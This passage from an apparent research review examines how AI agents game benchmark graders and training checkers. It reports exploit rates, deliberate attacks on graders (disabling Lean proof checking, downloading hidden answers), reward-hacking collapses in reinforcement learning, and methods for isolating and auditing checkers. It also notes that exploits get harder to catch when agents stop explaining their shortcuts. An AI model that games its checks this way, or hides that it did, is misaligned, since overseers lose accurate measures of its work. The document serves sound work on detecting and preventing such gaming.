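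These rates are far above CAISI's 0.1% to 4.8%, but the two reviews don't contradict each other. CAISI counted runs by older models, including failed runs, while Luo and colleagues counted tasks that newer models had passed, sometimes after several attempts. Luo and colleagues also cite an earlier METR finding that o3 gamed the scoring in 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but in only 0.7% on HCAST, a set of mostly software tasks. The agent can see the scoring function on some RE-Bench tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

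### What a determined attacker can get

Recorded runs show only the weaknesses that agents happened to use. To find others, researchers build or instruct an agent to cheat. In April 2026, a University of California, Berkeley team led by Hao Wang published the results of one such program. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that it solved no tasks but scored 100% on five benchmarks, roughly 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA (a test for general assistants), and 73% on OSWorld.

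The tasks in a benchmark usually share one grading system, so an agent that exploits a single weakness in that system can get a perfect score without doing the tasks. Wang's team blames poor isolation between the agent and the grader more than individual bugs in scoring code.

Like the near misses that auditors build, the program shows what a benchmark permits, not how much of an ordinary agent's score comes from gaming. Even if a benchmark can be gamed, the results on its leaderboard can be honest. But the Berkeley result does rule out the argument that a high score must reflect ability because nobody could get it otherwise.

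Zeng and colleagues told three leading models to find shortcuts on 1,860 command-line tasks, without showing them the checkers' code. A language-model judge confirmed exploits on 409 tasks (22%), including 47 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0. People reviewed the first 49 tasks with a confirmed exploit and found no mistakes by the judge. An earlier version of the project, *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026), had found 323 exploitable tasks out of 1,968 (16%). Even when told to cheat, the models solved the task legitimately in about a quarter of the runs that passed.

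### Thirteen models with no instruction to cheat

Thaman's study falls between recorded runs and deliberate attacks. The tasks contain natural opportunities for shortcuts, but the agent is told only to complete the task, with no mention of grading or monitoring. The four families of tasks are processing data, searching logs, speeding up a program and rebuilding damaged datasets.

In their survey, Gupta and Joshi cite this study for exploit rates of 0% to 22.3% across 13 frontier models, but that range combines two sets of tasks. The rates were 0% to 13.9% on the standard tasks, and the 22.3% comes from harder versions with more data, tighter limits and more decoys.

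| Model | Standard tasks | Hard versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The exploit rate rose for all 13 models on the hard versions of the tasks, although these offered the same opportunities to cheat. The hard versions differed in how much work they took to solve without cheating, with a median of 23 tool calls per successful solution, up from 12. A low exploit rate on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low on hard ones.

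Thaman graded correctness by recalculating the results outside the agent's environment, and detected exploits separately by applying fixed rules to the activity log. An exploit in this study is therefore not the same as an undeserved pass. An agent that triggered a rule could still get the right answer, as o3 did with the log index, or it could fail.

Exploit rates below 1% are best read as "close to zero". Each model attempted ten instances of each family, with six steps per instance, so a single exploit would be 1.7% of the steps in a family, yet Thaman reports rates as low as 0.3% for a family. The detection rules may also miss exploits. A manual check found none in 50 runs that the rules had cleared, but up to about 7% of such runs could still contain them. The tested models are well behind those of late 2026, and the large gaps between their rates are more informative than any single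 rate.

Thaman then tested four defences, separately and together. On average across models and tasks, agents exploited the original environment in 6.5% of cases.

| Defence | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random elements in intermediate files, which later steps must carry forward | 5.2% |
| Verification of each step | 4.4% |
| No access to files that the task doesn't need | 4.1% |
| Grader outside the agent's environment, with strict reading of its output | 3.8% |
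| All four | 0.8% |

The task success rate hardly changed, from 83.2% before the defences were added to 82.8% after. No single defence removed half of the exploits. If the four worked independently, together they would be expected to leave an exploit rate of about 1.3%, so combining them lost none of their effect.

### Isolating the grader

Thaman's most effective measure was moving the grader out of the agent's environment. Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) examined this kind of isolation in more detail in *BenchShield*. They selected 456 runs from more than 31,000 public ones, had three people review each, and found gaming in 314 (69%). This isn't an estimate of how common gaming is, because they chose which runs to label and some came from agents told to cheat. The collection is useful because it records how each exploit worked, step by step.

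For each exploit, the researchers identified which common security measures would have blocked it. Running the checker in a separate environment would have blocked the exploits on 82% to 95% of the affected tasks, depending on whether the agent had read hidden material, tampered with the grader, added undeclared files or supplied its own score. Making the task files read-only would have blocked about a third of the tampering exploits. Cutting off network access would have blocked only 2%, because nearly all the exploits in this collection were local. In Luo and colleagues' runs on SWE-bench Pro, leaked fixes were the main problem, which suggests different priorities.

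Two weaknesses remained under every isolation measure. Some checkers award a pass when the check crashes or times out, and some apply their rules correctly but the rules don't capture what the task means. Isolation doesn't fix either weakness because it only changes where the checker runs, and both come from how the checker interprets a result.

Two runs from Terminal-Bench 3 got past a checker that was already isolated. In one, the agent had to prove a theorem in Lean. It never touched the grader's machine, but it submitted code with a setting that turned off part of Lean's proof checking. The checker rebuilt the whole project in a clean environment, as designed, and gave an invalid proof full marks because the rebuild ran the agent's code with that setting included.

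In the other run, the agent had to work out which records in a telephone company's data belonged to the same customer. It found the task's public repository, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them to the required format. The result passed all ten tests. A different agent did the same task using only the records and got the same score. The checker cannot distinguish the two runs from the submitted files, because a correct file does not show how the agent produced it.

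### Recording what reaches the score

BenchShield tries to separate such cases by tracking everything that can influence the score. Before a run, it reads the task's files and maps the paths by which hidden information could reach the agent, or material the agent controls could reach the grader. During the run, it records which paths the agent uses. Language models then judge what can't be determined from the log, such as whether a downloaded file contained the answers. The verdict is that the run is clean, that the task has a weakness the agent didn't use, that the agent used or tried to use a forbidden path, or that the evidence is insufficient.

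On Terminal-Bench 3, the analysis of task files found 77% of the complete chains of weaknesses that past exploits had used. BenchJack, a scanner from the Berkeley team, found 23% with the same language model. Zheng and colleagues then tested the full system on 144 runs whose type was already known.

| Type of run | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, on a task with no weakness | 34 | 0 | 0 |
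| Honest, on a task with a weakness | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| Exploit | 50 | 2 | 8 |

The reported accuracy of 96% excludes the 18 runs that got no verdict. When those are counted, 84% of runs got a correct verdict. No exploit received a clean verdict, which matters most to someone certifying a score. Three of the 50 honest runs on weak tasks were wrongly flagged as exploits, so a person should review the evidence before an agent is disqualified. A full check costs $5 to $10 per run.

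A language model given only the transcript and the outcome was right on 36% of these runs. The researchers had chosen tasks where the files alone weren't enough to settle the question, so transcript review will often do better, but it depends heavily on what the agent writes about its own actions. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) cites results for language-model judges on 3,632 exploits, at a threshold that falsely flags 5% of honest runs. The judges caught 82% of exploits when given the agent's reasoning and its instruction to cheat, 62% when given an edited version of the reasoning without the instruction, and 44% when given only the actions. The 62% figure is the more realistic starting point, since agents in ordinary evaluations aren't instructed to cheat. An agent that stopped explaining its shortcuts would be considerably harder to catch.

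### Repairing checkers by attacking them

Zeng and colleagues use attacks to improve checkers. Their system first moves the checker into a separate environment and copies over only the files the agent was supposed to produce. One language model, the hacker, then reads the checker's code and tries to pass without doing the task. When it succeeds, a second model, the fixer, changes the checker or the list of files that are copied over. The hacker then attacks the repaired version, and the cycle repeats for up to 15 rounds on Terminal-Bench.

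The models that made the repairs were deliberately weaker than those used in the final test, because a benchmark has to withstand agents that don't exist when its makers write it. The table gives Claude Opus 5's results before and after the repairs, as shares of individual attempts.

| Benchmark | Honest attempts that pass | Attacks that succeed | Attacks that succeed with the checker's code in view |
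|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (102 tasks) | 93% → 91% | 70% → 12% | 99% → 63% |
| SETA, generated command-line tasks (155) | 95% → 90% | 90% → 35% | 99% → 74% |
| KernelBench, faster programs for graphics chips (53) | 99% → 98% | 93% → 0% | 98% → 81% |

Isolation alone accounted for much of the improvement in the third column. On Terminal-Bench, it reduced the attack success rate from 70% to 30%. Against an attacker who could read the checker, it had almost no effect (99% to 96%), and the later fall to 63% came from the rounds of attack and repair. The order of work also mattered. When the researchers collected up to 15 attacks first and then made a single repair, with the same validation, attackers who could read the checker still succeeded 83% of the time.

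The last column is the most worrying, and the case it describes is plausible. Many benchmarks publish their checkers, and METR concluded in August 2026 that agents that had broken out of an OpenAI evaluation seemed mainly focused on how it was scored.

A repair can also block one route to the answer and leave another open. On a SWE-bench Pro task, Luo and colleagues blocked access to a protected file through the repository's history. The old exploit failed when replayed, but one of seven fresh attempts found another copy of the file elsewhere in the environment. Three models had made a task from Agents' Last Exam look easy by finding the same published description of a robot in different repositories, so the researchers blocked all outside network access. Fable 5 then passed one of its three attempts legitimately, and the other two models failed all of theirs.

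Stricter checkers can reject good work, so Zeng and colleagues test each repair in three ways. They review it for changes to the task, rerun known correct solutions, and have a model solve the task afresh without seeing the checker. Honest attempts on Terminal-Bench passed 91% of the time with these safeguards and 71% without them. In one case, a repaired checker accepted all 11 known solutions but failed a new valid one, because the repair's list of files to copy omitted a file that the new solution needed.

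## Training experiments with a checker as the reward

Zeng and colleagues found weaknesses in checkers by telling a model to attack them. Reinforcement learning can lead a model to the same weaknesses without that instruction, because it makes the model more likely to repeat any output that passes.

### How a verdict changes the model

Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. Each training step has four parts:

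1. The model writes several answers to the same request, for example eight itineraries.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. The training program compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the model so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

The third part gives each answer an "advantage". If answer $i$ earns the reward $r_i$, and the rewards in its group have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, its advantage is

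$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

If two of eight itineraries pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each passing itinerary has an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one has −0.58. A useless itinerary that passes gets the same +1.73 as a good one. If the useless itinerary is the only one to pass, its advantage rises to +2.65, and training makes the other seven less likely, including any good itinerary that the checker wrongly rejected. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that request.

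Random false accepts do limited damage. If a checker passes every correct answer and a random 20% of wrong ones, correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0.2 on average. Training still favours correct answers, but the difference in average reward, which is the checker's $J$, is 0.8 instead of 1.

A false accept is more dangerous when it happens every time, because training rewards each instance and so makes the model produce that kind of wrong answer more often. Scripted checkers are attractive as graders because they are consistent, but that consistency also makes their false accepts repeatable. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) gives the example of a mathematics checker that accepts the first number in a response. Its small experiments show that even a simple search can reliably find such bugs.

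### One keyword and a collapse

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted errors in an otherwise perfect checker. The task was to add and subtract decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models for 500 steps, with four attempts at each question, and then tested them on 500 new questions, graded against the true answers. Before training, the models were right about 21% and 16% of the time.

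| Error planted in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B accuracy | OLMo3-7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
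| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The random errors mostly delayed learning, although OLMo was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. Models learned to avoid the systematic false rejections. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repeated English words, which made the language detector misclassify its answers.

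With the keyword "Certainly", the models put the word at the start of the answer and then did mostly correct arithmetic. Accuracy stopped rising once nearly every answer passed, because there was little left to learn from. With "python", however, they wrote something that looked like a Python program and made up its output. For the sum above, one model gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by what they call the conditional advantage of a trigger. Let $S_t$ be the answers that contain trigger $t$, and $A^*(y)$ the advantage that answer $y$ would have under a perfect checker. Then

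$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

It is positive if answers with the trigger tend to be better than average and negative if they tend to be worse. They repeated the experiment with about 60 three-word phrases, one training run per phrase. Four of the runs with OLMo show the pattern:

| Phrase that guarantees a pass | Answers containing it before training | Conditional advantage | True accuracy at the end |
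|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The last two phrases have almost the same conditional advantage, but only the more common one caused a collapse. The collapsed model ended up repeating its instructions, which contain "reason step by step", instead of answering. The other phrase was rare enough to disappear before training could reinforce it. The outcome also depends on the model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the trigger that ruined the other two models had no effect on it.

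The checker's error rate at the start of training would not have predicted these results. In another test, the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the correct value, which halved the range of wrong answers that passed. Final accuracy was lower than when it accepted near misses on both sides, probably because the models learned to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

These are artificial errors on a single arithmetic task, which made it possible to measure true accuracy throughout. The pattern held in three repeated runs and in a model with 32 billion parameters.

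### A trigger that works half the time

The collapse disappeared when "python" guaranteed a pass only half the time. The models stopped exploiting it and learned almost as well as with a perfect checker. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a conditional advantage that was too low. If the term has its original meaning, that can't be the full explanation, because conditional advantage depends on the true answers and not on how often the checker is wrong.

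Comparing the rewards suggests a better explanation. If the trigger always works, a wrong answer containing "python" earns as much as a correct answer, so getting the arithmetic right adds no reward. If the trigger works half the time, the wrong answer earns 0.5 on average, while a correct answer still earns 1. At the start, only about a fifth of answers without the trigger are correct, so using the trigger may still earn more. Once more than half of them are correct, they earn more on average than wrong answers with the trigger.

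The results at 80%, where a correct answer leads by only 1 to 0.8, fit this account. Qwen's accuracy at first fell as if it would collapse, began to recover after about 100 steps, and ended below the level reached with a perfect checker.

Occasional use of a better checker can have a similar effect. When Egashira and colleagues used the true checker on one step in ten, models that would have stopped improving mostly caught up. The researchers had to use it on every second step to prevent the "python" collapse. In most cases, the models kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

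### Listing labels instead of finding a rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied a weakness that nobody had put there on purpose. Each task describes a set of trains, some heading east and others west, and the model has to write a short logical rule that separates the two groups. In a minimal example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car.

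Many rules can be correct, so a simple checker applies the model's answer to the trains and tests only whether it predicts the right labels. The answer "train0 goes east, train1 goes west" passes, although it contains no rule and gives no label for a third train.

The stricter checker renames the objects before testing the answer. Train0 becomes t1, its car becomes c1, and the colours stay the same. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because no train is called train0 any more. A list disguised as a rule also fails, such as "a train goes east if it has car0_1 or any of several other named cars".

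Helff and colleagues trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B for about 500 steps, one with the simple checker as its reward and the other with the stricter checker. They scored both copies with both checkers on a scale from 0 to 10. The two scores for the copy trained with the simple checker rose together until about step 250. After that, its score from the simple checker kept rising while its score from the stricter checker levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points by the end. The gap stayed close to zero for the copy trained with the stricter checker.

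Because the two runs differed only in the reward, this is good evidence that the simple checker caused the shortcut. But there was only one run per checker, on one type of task. The repair also relies on a special feature of the task, that changing the names leaves every good answer valid. In a travel plan, renaming the restaurants would not reveal that the family lands at midnight.

Some finished models also take the shortcut of listing labels. On the 250 hardest tasks, GPT-5 nano did so 184 times. GPT-5 mini did so on none of the 1,000 tasks at low reasoning effort and on more than 80 at high effort. OLMo 3 with 32 billion parameters never did, but OLMo 3.1, which had longer reinforcement learning, did so 13 times. Helff and colleagues describe the shortcut as specific to models trained with checker rewards. None of the models without such training used it, although the researchers had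 to assume how OpenAI trained its models. Two OLMo 3 models had such training and did not use the shortcut.

### Leaky tests that did little harm

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compared two sets of unit tests for MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. The original tests average about three per exercise and accept some wrong programs. A later project added about 105 automatically generated tests per exercise. Zhang trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 exercises for 400 steps, using the original tests as the reward in five runs and the added tests in another five. Zhang then used the added tests to grade the models from both groups of runs on exercises they had not trained on.

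The model trained with the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward in training than the other version. On new exercises, it scored only 0.20 points lower, and a deficit above 0.75 points is unlikely. Both versions improved by two to three points on new MBPP exercises. Comparing only the training scores would have made the leaky tests look much better, although the two versions were about equally good.

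The model did not learn to produce more false accepts, which made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. For the exercise with the most persistent errors, the 55 programs that a full audit confirmed as wrong were all different, so the model had not settled on one way to exploit the checker, and untrained models made the same mistakes.

Training compares answers within a group, which helps explain this. When a correct program and a wrong one in the same group both pass, they get the same advantage, so training does not favour the wrong one. Training reinforces wrong programs alone only when every passing program in the group is a false accept, which happened in about 12% of the groups with at least one pass.

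The errors also differed from one exercise to the next. The word "python" earned a reward on every sum, but a program that mishandles one exercise's unusual inputs is no help on another. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found that gaming increased as the same false accept worked on more prompts. The effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model, which kept anything learned on one prompt from carrying over to another. In the same study, two repairs that removed the same number of checker errors led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart.

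Zhang's result supports continued use of slightly leaky tests only for small models and short training. Extending training to 800 steps did not increase false accepts, and with two other small models, false accepts were also concentrated on exercises with leaky tests. An average can also hide harm on a subset of exercises. On the 47 new MBPP exercises whose original tests were leaky, the model trained with those tests ended 1.6 points behind, but this estimate depends heavily on a few exercises, and the gap did not clearly recur with the other models.

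### Exploitability and the error rate

Gupta and Joshi also conclude from their 58 studies that the harm from a checker's errors depends less on how common they are than on whether the model can find and repeat them. Random errors mostly slow learning. False accepts that the model can trigger at will can halt or reverse progress, even if they are rare at first. Errors that the model can't trigger reduce accuracy gradually or have little effect.

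Given the number of studies, the evidence for this is narrow. Of the 46 that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. Most tasks were mathematical, and several central results come from a single run or a single pairing of model and judge.

The dependence on Qwen matters because other models can respond differently to the same errors. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 75.9% on MATH-500 when the checker made no errors and 72.0% when it reversed the verdict on 40% of the questions. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the verdicts were reversed. In another study, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points from random rewards and 29.1 from correct ones, while Llama models gained little or got worse with random rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had probably been trained on many of the test problems, since it could often complete them from the first 60% of the text. Some of its apparent tolerance for bad checkers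 may therefore come from memorization.

Models also differ in how readily they learn to cheat. Researchers trained six models to imitate a set of runs, 1.2% of which contained cheating, and then applied reinforcement learning. Two of the six, both Qwen models, began cheating within 100 steps, but Llama-3.1-8B cheated little or not at all.

Theory is also less developed for the errors that matter most, those that a model can exploit. Gupta and Joshi note that there is no mathematical account of these errors comparable to the one for random errors. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which training raises the checker's score while lowering correctness. It also proposes a correction that uses audited labels for some answers. In contextual bandits, simple problems in which each decision stands alone, the correction reduced gaming of the checker and increased correctness.

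### Agents trained with a checker

Gupta and Joshi, whose search ended in September 2026, found no training studies of how checker errors affect agents, but developers had already encountered the problem while building their systems. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes one case in a benchmark where agents use email, calendar and other apps on a simulated phone. The checker compares every action that changes something against a reference list. Rules check details that must match exactly, such as which email the agent answered, and a language model judges free text.

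In search tasks, the only action to check is the agent's final message to the user. During reinforcement learning, the agent began filling this message with increasingly complicated code. In one example, it had to name the contact who shared the most calendar events with the user. The judge passed a reply in which the agent wrote that it had found the answer, then gave a long string of nested template commands and no name.

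Froger and colleagues added a general check of the message's style, which stopped this in later experiments. On 450 runs labelled by hand, 99% of those the checker passed were successful, and it passed 95% of all successful runs. For a language model that judged the whole run by itself, the figures were 53% and 83%. The runs came from agents using various models on the benchmark, so these figures don't show how the checker would perform against an agent trained to satisfy it.

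In that case, the weak part was the judge, not the scripted rules. *Lean4AgenticRL* (October 2026) uses scripted rules to protect a judge. The judge rewards good working habits, such as fixing a program and testing it again, and an agent could imitate these habits by running the same test over and over. The scripts check for such patterns and give each step either 0 or −1. Because they never add to the reward, an agent can't earn any reward by gaming them.

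*Maco-RL* (November 2026) reports that agents in training copied solutions left exposed in their environment. In one early run on CodeWorld, a set of coding tasks, they did so in 12.33% of all attempts and 42.84% of rewarded attempts. This implies that at most 29% of attempts earned a reward, and at most 16.5% earned one without copying. The developers removed the leaks they had identified and protected the test files. On another set of tasks, graded by a language model, lenient treatment of invalid tool calls contributed to repeated collapses in the reward. After repairs that included giving such calls zero reward, training stayed stable for the next 100 steps.

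These reports show that agents exploit checkers during training, but the reports describe problems that developers found and fixed along the way. Helff and colleagues trained the same model with a flawed and a repaired checker on logic tasks, but no published study appears to have done this with an agent and compared the results.

### TravelPlanner's rules in training and testing

In *HiMAP-Travel*, Bui, Li and Liu (2026) trained an agent with TravelPlanner's own evaluator. A coordinator assigns each day of the trip a city and a rough share of the budget, and separate planners fill in the days at the same time. One Qwen3-8B model serves as both the coordinator and the planners. It was trained on TravelPlanner's 45 training requests for 100 passes, with a reward based mainly on whether the plan passed the evaluator's checks.

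The system passed 52.65% of the 1,000 test requests. An agent with the same model, training method and tools that planned the days in order passed 43.98%. The difference is good evidence that dividing the work helps an agent satisfy the rules. The system's pass rate on the validation requests was almost the same (52.78%), so the system had not simply memorized its 45 training requests.

The test used new requests but the same rules that had supplied the reward in training. If the agent had learned to exploit a gap in those rules, each plan that did so would also have counted as a success in the test. A shared record also enforces some of the rules during planning by blocking any booking that would exceed the budget or repeat a restaurant. Without this record, the validation pass rate fell to 43.2%.

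The main results are rule scores and measures of speed and cost, with no human assessment of the plans. *TripScore* found that experts liked a model's plans better after training on rules alone, but its rules covered pacing and other aspects of quality that TravelPlanner's thirteen rules leave out.

TravelPlanner's invented flight prices don't depend on the time of day, so a midnight arrival makes a plan no more or less likely to meet the budget rule. A sensible itinerary and one like the Ithaca plan get the same reward if both pass, just as correct and wrong programs did with Zhang's leaky tests. Training might leave the share of useless plans among the passes unchanged, or increase it if plans that ignore flight times meet the other rules more easily. The pass rate could rise by the same amount in either case, so it wouldn't show which had happened.

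## How to audit a checker and word the claim

To find out whether a higher pass rate means better plans, someone has to audit the checker. Suppose a travel company has an agent that plans weekend trips and reserves rooms and seats in a test copy of the booking system. A script with seven rules grades the result. The company and its numbers are invented.

### Needs before rules

The auditor first lists what the travellers needed, using real requests and the complaints and follow-up messages that came after them. The auditor reads the checker's rules only after making this list, because someone who reads the rules first tends to think of the needs those rules already cover.

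Whether an auditor reads the checker's code before or after designing the tests affects what the audit finds. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) altered correct runs to test whether two benchmarks' checkers would reject them. Every confirmed false accept was a run that completed the task but also changed something nobody had asked for. Alterations that introduced missing work or wrong values produced no confirmed false accepts. Abrich designed the alterations after reading the checkers' code, and acknowledges that this difference partly reflects the audit's focus.

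The company's auditor reads 200 requests, finds ten needs and matches them to the rules. The table's last column gives the results of a later test in which, for each need, the auditor alters 20 plans so that they no longer meet it.

| Need | Requests that state or imply it | Rule | Breaches caught (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights, hotels and attractions exist | 200 | Every entry matches the database | 20 |
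| A bed every night | 200 | Every night has a hotel | 20 |
| Room for the whole party | 200 | The room sleeps at least that many people | 20 |
| Cost within budget | 118 | Flights, hotel and meals cost no more than the budget | 13 |
| Attractions open when visited | 200 | The attraction opens on that day | 11 |
| Food the travellers can eat | 64 | At least one restaurant suits the stated diet | 6 |
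| Enough time at the destination | 200 | None | 0 |
| Short distances between stops | 171 | None | 0 |
| Step-free access | 9 | None | 0 |
| No unwanted reservations | 200 | None | 0 |

The seventh rule, which forbids repeating a restaurant, matches no need on the list, so it may do nothing but cause false rejects. The frequencies help to set priorities, but they aren't enough by themselves, because a rare need can still be essential. Few travellers ask for step-free access, but a plan without it can ruin their trip.

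### Plans of known quality

For 40 of the requests, the auditor submits an empty plan, a reference plan and four other valid plans. Yin and colleagues explain that such a set can expose three kinds of useless checker. A bad plan, such as the empty one, exposes a checker that accepts everything, the reference plan exposes one that rejects everything, and the other valid plans expose one that accepts only the reference. The valid plans should differ in substance as well as wording. Of the 1,344 valid variants in *VerifierBench*, 840 changed only the presentation and 504 used a different method or path.

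The company's checker rejects all 40 empty plans and passes all 40 reference plans, but it rejects 12 of the 160 other valid plans. Seven of these include a second visit to a restaurant the travellers would happily revisit. The other five use a night train, so one night has no hotel.

The auditor should also submit a plan that the checker can't fully read, such as one with a missing price. Yin and colleagues had to drop all 37 of their Terminal-Bench tasks, 35 of them because the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. A budget rule that skips an item without a price has the same flaw.

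### Breaking needs and deleting rules

Next, the auditor takes good plans that pass and breaks one need at a time. For example, the auditor might move a museum visit to an hour when the museum is closed, or add a second reservation for the same room. The company's checker misses 110 of the 200 breaches, or 55%. That isn't its false-accept rate, because real plans won't break every need equally often.

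A change counts as a breach only if it makes the plan bad, and the auditor has to confirm this without relying on the checker. Abrich repeated the last change to the data in 48 tasks from AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, and the checker passed 39 of the altered runs. In 33 of these, the repeat added no counted change to the data, so Abrich confirmed only six as false accepts. In one of the six, the agent had to ask three coworkers for their share of a dinner bill and sent one of them the request twice. The checker passed this run because it matched requests to people and did not count how many each person received.

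Programs can run such tests on a large scale. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) planted 17,857 errors in computer tasks that span several applications, and 5,929 of them (33%) got past every check. Some of these may have been harmless, so the 33% isn't necessarily a rate of false accepts.

The auditor then deletes one rule at a time and rechecks all the plans to see whether any verdict changes, as Zhang and colleagues did. When the company's auditor deletes the rule that every entry must exist, no verdict changes, even though the checker caught all 20 plans with invented entries. Each of those plans contained an invented museum, which also fails the opening rule because it has no opening days in the database. The auditor then adds plans with invented flights, which only the deleted rule would catch.

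### Blind review of real plans

Froger and colleagues tested the Gaia2 checker by altering reference actions in a similar way. They note that these tests run quickly but catch only behaviour that someone anticipated, and that the altered runs may not resemble what an agent would do. An audit therefore also needs people to review plans the agent wrote itself.

The company's agent writes 1,000 plans, and 700 pass the checker. Two professional trip planners review 100 of the passing plans and 100 of the failing ones, chosen at random, without knowing which are which. They judge each plan against a written standard based on the list of needs.

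| Checker's verdict | Plans | Reviewed | Judged good | Estimated good plans | Estimated bad plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 700 | 100 | 70 | 490 | 210 |
| Fail | 300 | 100 | 20 | 60 | 240 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 90 | 550 | 450 |

The checker passes an estimated 210 of the 450 bad plans, so its false-accept rate is 47%. It rejects 60 of the 550 good plans, a false-reject rate of 11%. The unscaled counts from the reviewed plans would give 27% (30 of 110) and 22% (20 of 90). Both figures would be wrong because the sample contains a third of the failures but only a seventh of the passes.

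*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) applies this kind of weighting to a review of 30 runs. The reviewer saw neither the grader's verdict nor the name of the model. The written standard mattered because it counted any file edit, while the reviewer treated some edits as too minor to count.

Auditors can find errors faster by reviewing cases where two graders disagree. In *Back to Basics* (2026), a person reviewed 120 of 3,759 runs by web agents, and the sample deliberately included extra disputed runs. When only the language-model judge had passed a run, the reviewer agreed with it 34 times out of 36. When only the scripts had passed a run, the reviewer agreed with them 19 times out of 24. Each grader had therefore rejected many good runs. But the scripts' error rate on all runs would be far below 34 in 36, because those 36 runs were all disputed.

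### Which sample estimates which rate

| What the auditor tests | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Random passes | The share of passes that are bad |
| Random failures | The share of failures that are good |
| Both, weighted by their numbers, or a random sample of all plans | The false-accept rate, the false-reject rate and the share of good plans |
| Plans broken on purpose | The share of those particular breaches that the checker catches |
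| Plans by an adversary | Whether a cheap pass exists, but not how often ordinary agents find it |

A report should give the denominator of every error rate, as *KernelAudit* (2026) does in its tests of checkers for GPU programs. The six checkers missed between 43% and 81% of the bad programs and rejected between 9 and 21 of the 172 good ones.

Finding no errors in a small sample is weak evidence. If a checker passes a share $p$ of bad plans, the chance that it catches all of $n$ randomly chosen bad plans is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that is still plausible at 95% confidence makes this chance 5%:

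$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a checker accepts none of 60 bad plans, its true false-accept rate could still be as high as 4.9%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 bad plans, and the checker must reject all of them. Reviewers also have to find the bad plans. With the company's agent, where 45% of plans are bad, they would need to review about 133 randomly chosen plans to find 60 bad ones. If only 5% were bad, they would need to review about 1,200.

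These calculations assume that the plans are independent, but plans for the same request often share an error. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a rule checker's mistakes on eight attempts at the same question. With the same correlation, 80 plans, eight for each of ten requests, would give about as much information as 17 independent plans (80 / (1 + 7 × 0.53)). Reviewing one plan for each of 80 requests is better.

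The company's 200 reviews indicate that between about 48% and 62% of the plans are good. That range is narrow enough to show that the 70% pass rate overstates the share of good plans, but too wide to compare similar agents. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 55% and 60% good plans, the company would need about 1,500 independent reviews for each agent.

### When reviewers disagree

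Reviewing more plans won't resolve differences in the standards that reviewers apply. Suppose one of the company's planners rejects 24 of the 100 passing plans, the other rejects 38, and they settle on 30 after discussing their differences. The company should report all three numbers, because a different pair of planners might have settled on a different total.

The audit by Dong and colleagues shows how large this effect can be. On the 104 runs that people reviewed, one group judged 20.2% of the verdicts wrong and the other 13.5%, while the two language models judged 13.5% and 7.7% wrong. The gap would probably be smaller on a random sample, because these runs included every run on which the models disagreed.

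Reviewers also need enough evidence. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, one model found 8 false rejects instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10. Similarly, a trip planner who sees hotel names but no map will miss long journeys.

Reviewers won't be able to decide whether some plans are good or bad. *KernelAudit* counts all unresolved cases as good, then all as bad, and reports both results. If the company's planners judged 65 passing plans good and 25 bad but couldn't decide on 10, the share of bad plans among the passes would be between 25% and 35%, before allowing for sampling error.

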